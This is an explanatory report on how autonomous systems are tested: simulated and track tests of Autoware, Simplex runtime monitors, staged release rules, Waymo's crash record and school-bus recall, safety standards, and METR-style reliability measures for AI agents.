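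The first test covers 14 competencies, such as following a car, turning left across traffic and responding to a pedestrian. To set its difficulty, the testers compared the response each case requires with what human drivers do. For vehicles that cut in, they took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and counted a case as high-risk if the car had to brake harder than about 99% of the human drivers did. They left out cases that needed little or no reaction and cases in which nobody could avoid a crash. They ran each of the test's 783 cases three times because the software doesn't always behave the same way. If the car has a collision in any run, it fails the whole competency.

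Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14:

| Passed | Failed (share of runs with a collision) |
|---|---|
| A vehicle cutting in | Pedestrian crossing away from a crossing (79%) |
| Following a car | Oncoming vehicle drifting into the lane (71%) |
| A vehicle drifting over from the next lane | Another vehicle turning left (56%) |
| Pedestrian on a crossing | Another vehicle entering a roundabout (46%) |
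| Stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane | Turning right (32%) |
| Traffic lights | Entering a roundabout (7%) |
| | Another vehicle turning right (3%) |
| | Turning left across traffic (3%) |

A "failed" result can mean anything from a collision in four out of five runs to 7 collisions in 273 runs. The software also didn't always drive well when it passed. It avoided vehicles that cut in largely by overreacting, and it usually waited several seconds to move after a pedestrian had left a crossing.

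Liu and colleagues chose the cases so that passing them all would show, with 95% confidence, that a car has the competency. This assumes that a car that passes one case will also pass those close to it, with a wider margin around easier cases. Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested eight open-source autopilots and found that most failed some easier tests after passing harder ones, which gives reason to doubt this assumption.

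In the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware.Universe drove about 3,500 laps of the simulated streets. Liu and colleagues estimate that it crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, compared with 3.00 times per million miles for human drivers in Michigan. The test also revealed faults that the testers weren't looking for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, the software sometimes planned a new path and then got stuck, a bug that its developers fixed after the testers reported it. On roundabouts, it didn't slow for aggressive drivers until they were in its path. It once stopped in the middle of a junction for a car that was facing a red light, because its predictions didn't account for traffic lights.

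A system that crashes every 330 miles is easy to measure, because ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. This trial therefore gives little evidence about how the method performs on a car as safe as a human driver, for which it would be most useful. Liu and colleagues also note that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's.

Liu and colleagues then ran both tests on the real track. A Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software faced a dummy car turning left across its path and a dummy child crossing the road, both on low robotic platforms. It passed all ten cases, five of each kind. Ten passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, and the team presents them as a demonstration of the method, not an assessment of the Tesla. A Lincoln running Autoware.Universe drove laps among virtual vehicles and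 crashed in various ways. In one crash, a virtual car ran a red light and the Lincoln braked but still hit it.

A 2025 preprint by Liu and colleagues gave earlier results for the same system, under the name Driver Licensing Test. Autoware.Universe also scored 6 out of 14 in that version, but with different passes and failures. It passed the left turn and the roundabout entry that it failed in 2026, and failed the vehicle cutting in and the one drifting over from the next lane, both of which it passed in 2026. The number of cases had changed for three of these four, so the choice of cases may explain part of the difference. A regulator relying on such a list would want to know how much it would change if the cases changed again. The crash rate, number of laps and hours of computing are identical in the two versions, so the second test was apparently not repeated.

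### Whether simulated rates hold on the road

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the accelerated test gives the same average result as ordinary simulation. If the simulated traffic is unrealistic, both methods will give the same wrong rate.

Suppose the taxi fails on two trips in a million, but simulated drivers are too careful, so the simulated rate is only one in a million. With 10,000 well-chosen runs, testers get an estimate of one in a million, give or take 10%. With a million such runs, the margin shrinks to 1%, but the estimate is still half the true rate. More runs reduce the sampling error but not the simulator's error, so beyond a certain point testers gain more by improving the simulator.

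One source of such error is the assumed frequency of dangerous situations. If a crash requires three independent mistakes by other drivers, and each is twice as common as the model assumes, the true crash rate is eight times the estimate. With importance sampling, testers can partly correct for this by reweighting their existing runs with different values of p. If vans in another city brake hard twice as often, the weights of the runs with hard braking double, without new simulations. This works only for conditions that the simulator varied. The Michigan traffic model concentrates on other vehicles and the shape of the road, so reweighting its runs could not show what happens in snow.

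The behaviour of other road users is a second source of error. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* warns that people may drive differently around a driverless car, for instance by cutting in front because they expect it to give way. Simulated drivers can also behave unrealistically just before a crash. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared two existing crash generators with reconstructions of real crashes. Real drivers mostly braked in the last few seconds, but the generated drivers tended to keep accelerating towards the car under test. A car tested against such drivers may look worse than it is, because they do nothing to help avoid the crash.

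Peng and colleagues' own generator, CrashSim, retrieves a similar real crash and uses it to guide how the simulated drivers notice the danger and respond. Its crashes were closer to real ones in braking, timing and mix of crash types. Part of that agreement is built in, because CrashSim uses national statistics to choose which type of crash to create.

The Michigan model raises the same question. Human-driven traffic in the simulated Mcity crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00, and the mix of crash types resembled that of the surrounding city. But Liu and colleagues had adjusted the frequencies of human error until the simulated crashes matched real statistics, so the match shows that the model can reproduce the figures used to tune it. Predicting the crash rate of a different city, or of later years, without further adjustment would be a stronger check. Even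 a correct prediction would validate the crash rate only for simulated human drivers, not for a driverless car among them.

Sensors are the third source. In the Autoware tests, Liu and colleagues bypassed perception and gave the software the exact positions of everything around it, so their crash rate covers only prediction and planning errors. A perception failure like the one in Tempe could not have happened in this simulator. The laps on the real track didn't test perception either, because the other vehicles were virtual and the software again received exact positions. They do show how a real car brakes and steers in response to the software's commands.

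### Learned simulators

An end-to-end system needs camera images to drive, so testers can't bypass its perception. Simulating these images convincingly by hand is laborious, so developers have begun to train neural networks to do it. A world model is a network that learns from recordings to predict what will happen next, often including what the sensors will register. Testers give it the car's latest action, and it generates the next moment. Waymo's 2026 world model is one example. Liu and colleagues think that world models could improve simulated sensors and simulated human behaviour over long periods, but that more research is needed.

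*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* gives some grounds for optimism about simulating driving behaviour. It describes NeuralNDE, a learned traffic model that its developers believe is the first to reproduce real statistics for both normal driving and the rate, type and severity of crashes. NeuralNDE simulates how vehicles move, but not what a camera would see.

A learned simulator has some of the same weaknesses as a learned driver. The recordings it is trained on contain few crashes, so it has the least data for the moments that determine a crash rate. It also runs in a closed loop, generating each moment from its own earlier output, so small errors can accumulate. A simulated pedestrian whose size changes slightly between images may look fine to a person but confuse the software under test.

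Testers can therefore decide whether to rely on such a simulator by checking that the software makes the same mistakes, equally often, on generated images as on real images of the same scenes. How realistic the images look is a poor measure. A moderate amount of recorded driving is enough to make this comparison for common mistakes, but for the rarest ones testers again have too few real examples.

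Testers also still need p, how often the simulated situation occurs in real driving. A world model may be able to generate a flooded street on request, but to turn the car's behaviour there into a failure rate, testers have to know how often the streets it drives on flood. Weather records can supply that figure, but testers would need to collect their own data on how often cyclists ride out from behind parked vans.

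## Monitoring, staged release and evidence from operation

A company that develops self-driving cars learns mainly by putting them on the road how often cyclists ride out from behind parked vans. Some conditions don't exist before release, such as thousands of cars running the same software in one city, or human drivers who have learned that a driverless taxi always gives way. The software also changes, so after a year the version on the road may differ a good deal from the one that passed the tests. Developers therefore keep testing after release, and they need a way to limit the harm from failures they haven't yet found.

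### A simple controller behind a complex one

A runtime monitor is a separate program that watches a system in operation and triggers a fallback when the system breaks a stated condition. Control engineers often build it into what they call the Simplex architecture. As *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains, this has a complex controller that aims for good performance and offers no guarantees, a trusted controller that keeps the system safe but may perform worse, and a monitor that switches between them. In the taxi, the complex controller could be a neural network, and the trusted one a short program that brakes to a stop in its lane. Ten times a second, they go through these steps:

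1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the taxi will be at the next check if it carries out the command.
3. The monitor calculates whether the trusted controller could still stop the taxi safely from there.
4. If so, the taxi carries out the command. If not, the trusted controller takes over.
5. The complex controller regains control when a release condition holds, for example when the taxi has stopped and the road ahead is clear.

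The third step is the difficult one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no command can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to keep the car within a smaller set of states, called recoverable states, from which the trusted controller can always obey the rule.

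### How early the switch must come

Suppose a taxi travels at speed v towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor has to switch when the gap is no smaller than

d = v·(T + τ) + v²/(2a) + m

where T is the time between checks, τ is the time the brakes take to act, a is the deceleration and m is a margin for errors in measuring the gap. At 50 km/h and 6 m/s², the braking distance v²/(2a) is 16 metres, as before. With T = 0.1 seconds and τ = 0.3 seconds, the taxi travels another 5.6 metres before it starts to slow down. A margin of 1 metre brings the total to about 23 metres. A monitor that allowed only for the 16 metres of braking could let the taxi hit the obstacle at 30 km/h.

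The distance rises to 39 metres on packed snow and to 76 metres on a dry road at 100 km/h. The monitor also has to switch about 2 metres earlier if the complex controller's last command was to accelerate at 2 m/s² and the taxi does so until the brakes act. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the usual way of allowing for this, which is to shrink the set of recoverable states by the furthest the system could move in one time step.

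A formula like this takes almost no time to evaluate. For systems with many variables, however, the recoverable states are hard to calculate in advance, and engineers often have to settle for a set much smaller than the true one. Hobbs and colleagues describe a monitor that instead simulates the fallback manoeuvre during operation and checks that it ends safely. This handles changing surroundings better but depends on an accurate forecast. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, also check the fallback's commands during operation, so engineers don't have to prove the fallback safe beforehand. In their simulations, neural networks sometimes gave groups of F-16 fighters unsafe commands, but the checks prevented every collision. Simulation takes time, so some designs follow a stored safe plan if the result comes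 too late, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026).

The F-16's ground-avoidance system works similarly, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

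### What testers still have to check

According to Hobbs and colleagues, developers can change the complex controller without verifying the monitor again. This would be a great advantage for a fleet that receives frequent updates. But they warn that a monitor does not replace confidence in the complex controller, and the monitor can fail in several ways.

The monitor can miss a danger. If the complex controller creates a danger once every 10,000 miles and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of them, a danger goes undetected once every 10 million miles. Checking that figure on the road would take 30 million failure-free miles, but testers can check the monitor's miss rate with about 3,000 staged dangers. The calculation assumes that dangers on the road are no harder to detect than the staged ones. If the complex controller creates a danger because it fails to recognise a cyclist, a monitor that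 uses the same perception software will probably miss the cyclist too.

False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. At ten checks a second, a false-alarm rate of one in a million means that each car brakes needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, this happens 1,440 times a day, and any of those stops could cause a rear-end collision. The monitor could wait for three alarms in a row, but at 50 km/h the car travels another 2.8 metres while it waits. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking was a more extreme version of this compromise.

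The switch needs its own tests. If the complex controller regains control as soon as the taxi is back in a recoverable state, it may repeat the command that caused the problem, and the taxi will alternate between braking and accelerating. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the trusted controller in charge until the release condition holds. The handover can also happen while the taxi is swerving, which leaves less grip for braking. A taxi swerving at 6 m/s² on dry asphalt can brake at only about 5 m/s². If it keeps swerving, its braking distance at 50 km/h grows from 16 to 19 metres. The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that this protection is lost if the operating system crashes the monitor or the trusted controller. Testers can check for this by deliberately crashing or overloading the computer.

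Finally, the fallback has to end somewhere safe. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it could fly in circles as its fallback. A taxi can stop, but not safely on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a freeway, and many taxis stopping at once across a city block ambulances. In these situations the trusted controller has to be able to drive the taxi somewhere safer, which makes the controller more complicated and harder to verify.

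### Releasing a system in steps

Developers can also limit harm by exposing few people to a new system at first. They often begin with silent running, in which a human drives while the software receives live sensor data and chooses commands that the car doesn't carry out. This tests the software on real conditions, as often as they occur on the road, but like replaying a recorded drive, it doesn't test the closed loop. They then move to cars with a safety driver, then to a small driverless fleet, and then to more cars, streets and kinds of weather.

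Each step needs a rule for moving to the next step and a rule for stopping. The thresholds below are illustrative and assume a taxi company whose 50 cars drive a combined 10,000 miles a day.

| Step | What testers count | Go on after | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | plans that would have caused a crash, judged in simulation | 30,000 miles with none | one occurs |
| Safety driver on board | crashes that the driver had to prevent | 300,000 miles with none | one occurs |
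| 50 driverless cars | crashes with an injury | 2 million miles with at most two | a third occurs |
| New roads or weather | the same, counted only under the new conditions | 2 million miles with at most two | a third occurs |

After a stop, engineers correct the fault and restart the count. The first two rules follow from the 3/r calculation. Meeting them shows with 95% confidence that such events happen less than once in 10,000 miles and less than once in 100,000 miles, respectively.

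The third rule compares the taxi with human drivers, who have an estimated 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the cities where Waymo operates, or about 7.5 in 2 million miles. The taxi passes if it has at most two injury crashes in 2 million miles. A taxi with the human crash rate would pass only 2% of the time, while one with Waymo's reported rate of 0.67 per million miles would pass 85% of the time. The fourth rule requires a new calculation if human drivers have a different injury crash rate under the new conditions.

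The benefit of starting with a small fleet is clearest if the taxi turns out to be unsafe. At ten times the human injury rate, a fleet of 50 would have its third injury crash after about eight days, while a fleet of 4,000 would have about 30 on its first day.

A company has to set the mileage and the crash limit before the test. If it can keep extending a disappointing test, even a taxi no safer than a human driver will eventually go 2 million miles with two injury crashes or fewer.

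### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Waymo's record is the largest body of evidence of this kind. On its safety data page, Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
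| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The page's figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and three serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. If the benchmark is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85% for all injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious ones. The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with an expected 404, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with an expected 169.

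To match the benchmark to its driving, Waymo used police crash records from the counties where it operates and left out freeways. It gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this increase, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo did not make this adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better on those measures.

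Peer-reviewed papers describe the method, but Waymo's own researchers helped develop it. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, took a different approach in the preprint *Rise of the machines*. They read the reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates and incidents that didn't count as crashes on public roads, they had 736 crashes involving various companies' cars. They judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 159 of them to the police. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver. Waymo had driven about 50 million miles without a driver.

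In the table, a rate ratio of 0.32 means that Waymo's cars had 32% as many crashes per mile as human drivers in the same urban areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| T-bone or angled collision | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
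| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Any non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

The two analyses found similar reductions in injuries, 82% and 81%, but their results for individual cities differ more. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, while Teoh and colleagues' figures show 76% fewer injury crashes and only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. Streetsblog's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the 35% figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

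The choice of benchmark matters a great deal in San Francisco. Without its adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo estimates a human injury rate of about 4.6 per million miles there, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. In Phoenix, both estimates are 1.33. The most likely reason for the gap is that Teoh and colleagues counted human driving across the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense districts its cars serve. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but the result depends on how well the weighting works.

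The most common criticism is that the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues accept that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a car "safe". Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers would require knowing how many miles such people drive, which nobody records. Insurance claims offer a partial answer. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent models with modern safety features.

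Waymo's injury figures could also look better because some of its cars are empty. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, and 81% of those 31 crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car was occupied. But airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in crashes where an airbag opened is as large as the reduction in injuries.

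Both analyses also rely on Waymo's mileage figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this by comparing only the mix of crash types. If the rate of one type falls by more than the overall crash rate, that type will make up a smaller share of crashes. The paper's results point the same way, but its method can't show whether the overall rate has fallen.

The figures combine many software versions, which is a harder problem for anyone judging the current one. If the latest update made the cars twice as dangerous, the change might not appear in the total for months.

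### Outcomes still too rare to judge

Waymo states that it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in its 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 on the same roads, and at that rate there is a 33% chance of having none. In 271 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about six. The difference would be convincing at the 95% level only if Waymo's cars had been involved in at most one. They have been involved in at least one, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car then hit him and drove off, according to *Data*, a news article about the company's record in Phoenix.

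City-level figures for serious injuries can mislead for the same reason. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two serious-injury crashes over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

More driving settles some questions. Teoh and colleagues' interval for crashes with cyclists ranges from 62% fewer to more than three times as many. Waymo's later data include nine crashes that injured cyclists, where 65 were expected, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

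### School buses: did the remedy work?

Crash rates also don't capture dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus, close to children who were getting off. When NHTSA opened an investigation that October, it reasoned that earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. By 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 such incidents.

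Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November and claimed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation. The school district reported five more incidents that month after the company said it had made updates (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children got on and off buses, and that Waymo refused. On 24 November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked the company on NHTSA's behalf whether it had stopped operating at those times and whether it had a suitable fix.

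On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation that the features for making way for priority vehicles could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on to clear the road.

The NTSB is investigating two more incidents in Austin, on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

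Both statements can be true, but they don't resolve the question. About 13 school weeks passed between the release of the faulty software in August 2025 and the update, and nearly three times as many passed between the update and NHTSA's query. If the update had changed nothing and the cars had met the same number of buses each week, nearly three-quarters of the violations would have come after it. A majority of violations after the update is therefore consistent with a modest improvement, but not with a complete fix.

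The absence of citations is more informative. Austin's 19 incidents amount to about 1.5 a week. At that rate, two weeks of school without an incident would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen at all. Showing that it had fallen by 90% would take about 20 such weeks, roughly the amount of school between the end of March and the query. But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and issues a ticket, and the number of citations could also fall because Waymo's cars spent less time near schools.

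Better evidence would start with the number of stopped school buses that the cars encountered, which Waymo's logs should contain. If the old software drove past one stopped bus in 500, and the company claims that the new software is at least ten times better, it has to show a rate below one in 5,000. By the 3/r rule, that requires 15,000 encounters with no violations, or about 24,000 with one violation. A fleet that encountered 500 stopped buses a day would reach 15,000 in 30 school days. Cameras on the buses could provide an independent count. They also record human drivers, so the recordings could be used to test Waymo's claim that its cars do better than people.

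Testers don't have to wait for all of this before an update goes out. They can recreate the recorded violations in a closed-loop simulator, confirm that the old software drives on and the new software stays stopped, and then vary the position of the bus and the traffic behind it. They should also check that the cars still make way for ambulances, in case the change to the rule has broken that behaviour. If the old software doesn't fail in the simulator, either the diagnosis is wrong or the simulator leaves out something that matters.

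### Safety cases, standards and regulation

Before releasing a new version, Waymo judges whether it is safe enough using what it calls a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The people who write one divide a broad claim into smaller ones until they can support each with a test, a calculation or a record. Waymo uses its crash record afterwards to check its methods, and doesn't present it as proof that a new version is safe enough to release.

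For the taxi, one of the smaller claims might be "the monitor brakes in time for any stationary obstacle at up to 50 km/h". The evidence would include the 23-metre calculation, measurements of how quickly the brakes act and the results of 3,000 staged dangers. The argument also has to include its assumptions, such as a dry road. An assessor can then look for gaps, though a well-written argument can still be wrong, as Strigini has warned about expensive safety analyses in general.

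UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, first published in 2020, with a third edition in 2023. It requires developers to cover a long list of hazards and topics and to have the result independently assessed. It sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular test. It also asks for safety performance indicators, measurements that would reveal during operation that a claim is false. For the claim that a taxi waits for school buses, a suitable indicator is the number of violations per 10,000 encounters. If that number rose, the developer would have to re-examine the safety case as well as correct the software.

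ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, describes how to test an automated driving system using scenarios based on what can disturb a car's perception, the surrounding traffic and the control of the vehicle. The aim is to avoid crashes that a competent and careful driver could reasonably foresee and prevent. The standard applies to freeways and similar roads, so it doesn't cover most of the streets where robotaxis operate.

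Regulators differ in how much of this they demand before release. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its standard, which is a stricter benchmark than the average driver in Waymo's comparison. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Since 2022, the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles have required manufacturers to have an audited safety management system and to report on vehicles in service. In January 2026, a United Nations working party approved a draft global regulation that would require a safety case and monitoring in service, and sent it for a vote that June.

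In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval for the driving software. NHTSA relies mainly on crash reports, investigations and recalls after release. States such as California issue permits and can restrict them, as California did after Waymo's closed-lane failures. NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021, but companies don't have to report how many miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Outsiders can't calculate crash rates for companies that don't. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concludes that the present system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring if driverless fleets expand widely.

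## Testing AI agents: long tasks, many copies and delegated work

Researchers can compare driverless taxis with human drivers because both drive miles on the same streets and have crash records. The work of AI agents has no common unit like the mile. One agent may spend an afternoon repairing a program while another books a flight, and failures can range from a wrong date to a deleted database.

An agent's closed loop consists of calls to software tools, such as a search engine or a program that edits files. Suppose a job takes 200 calls, and each has a 0.5% chance of an error that ruins the job unless the agent repairs it. An agent that repairs none of these errors finishes 37% of its jobs, and one that repairs nine out of ten finishes 90%. Copies of an agent are easier to make than taxis, because a developer can start thousands in a few minutes. An agent can also add decision levels during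 a job by assigning parts of the work to other agents, whereas a taxi's designers fix its levels in advance.

Testers of agents also lack some advantages that vehicle testers had. A taxi's monitor can calculate when to brake from the car's speed and the road's grip, but there is no equation for the limits of what a language model may do next. An agent's operating domain is hard to define too. A company can confine its taxis to mapped streets, but people ask a general-purpose agent for whatever they like, and the mix of requests can change within a week.

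In other respects agents are easier to test. Testers can copy an agent's digital surroundings, restart a task from exactly the same point and run hundreds of tests at once. Many tasks have no deadline, so an agent can wait for a person's approval before it deletes a file, whereas a driverless taxi can't wait for approval before it brakes.

### Measuring a task by the time people need

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The paper reports that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

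As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first pays experts to attempt the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some it has only an estimate. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve for the probability of success on a task of length t:

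S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success, is h × 4^(−1/β).

The horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long an agent can run unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The human times are also for people new to the program in question, and someone who already knew it would often need less time.

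### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that a simpler curve fitted METR's early results about as well. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord attributes this to long tasks consisting of many subtasks that must all succeed, and to agents recovering poorly from earlier mistakes. The same reasoning applies to the taxi's 12,000 independent steering decisions.

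The model makes a prediction that needs no further data. Whatever the agent, the 80% horizon should be

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

of the 50% horizon. The table compares this with results from METR's original set of tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

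Ord considered the first ratio close enough, given the noise in the data, but the last ratio is far off. With a constant hazard, Opus 4.5 would have an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes and would fail 6% of 27-minute tasks instead of 20%. Someone who used the constant-hazard model to decide which short jobs an agent could do unsupervised would see more than three times as many failures as expected.

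Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve, the standard next step up in complexity:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The constant s sets the scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 predicts a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons. Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 implies a k of about 0.48, but Hamilton's estimate for that model was close to the others. Ord finds this puzzling and suspects there is too little data on any single model.

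For most practical uses, an 80% success rate is too low, and the choice of curve matters far more at higher reliability. If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant hazard implies that it succeeds 99% of the time on tasks of about ten minutes, while a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 implies that it does so only on tasks of about 37 seconds. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that the data don't show which is right. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a handful of broken tasks could distort the result.

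### What a falling hazard does not prove

The curves can't show that an agent becomes more reliable once it has got through the start of a job, because each task in the suite has only one length. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but its half-life is eight hours on half the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Its average success rate is 58% on one-hour tasks, 45% on two-hour tasks and 36% on four-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 58% at one hour would give 34% at two hours and 12% at four. The overall hazard appears to fall only because success on the longer tasks comes almost entirely from those with the eight-hour half-life.

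Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that whenever β is less than 1, METR's curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. Measuring the same curve more precisely would therefore not show which of these is happening.

Running each task more than once does help. With a constant hazard, two runs both succeed on a one-hour task exactly as often as one run succeeds on a two-hour task. In the example above, both figures are 45%. If the hazard rises during the task, two successes are more common than that, and if it falls, they are less common. In the Weibull case, the probability that two runs both succeed is

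S(2^(1/k) · t)

so testers can calculate k by comparing the two curves.

When Ruiqi Zhao applied this to METR's published runs, no analysis gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the original suite, comparing runs launched at different times pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models. In the newer suite, the same comparison pointed to a rising hazard for three of the five models with enough such runs. However, an analysis of all runs in that suite, limited to tasks with measured human times, did so for none of ten models. The results depend on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though Zhao checked it.

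Even a rising k could mean either that errors compound within a task or that the difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. To find out which, testers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths. Until someone does this on a large scale, companies have little basis for deciding whether to supervise the first hour of a job or the last.

### Copies that fail on the same tasks

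An agent with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks can succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance at each one. According to METR, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose a company runs six copies on one such task and needs only one to succeed. If every run were an independent coin toss, all six would fail 1.6% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, and even odds on the mixed third, all six fail about 34% of the time, because extra copies don't help on tasks the model always fails. A test that ran each task once would miss this common-mode failure, because it would give a 50% success rate in either case.

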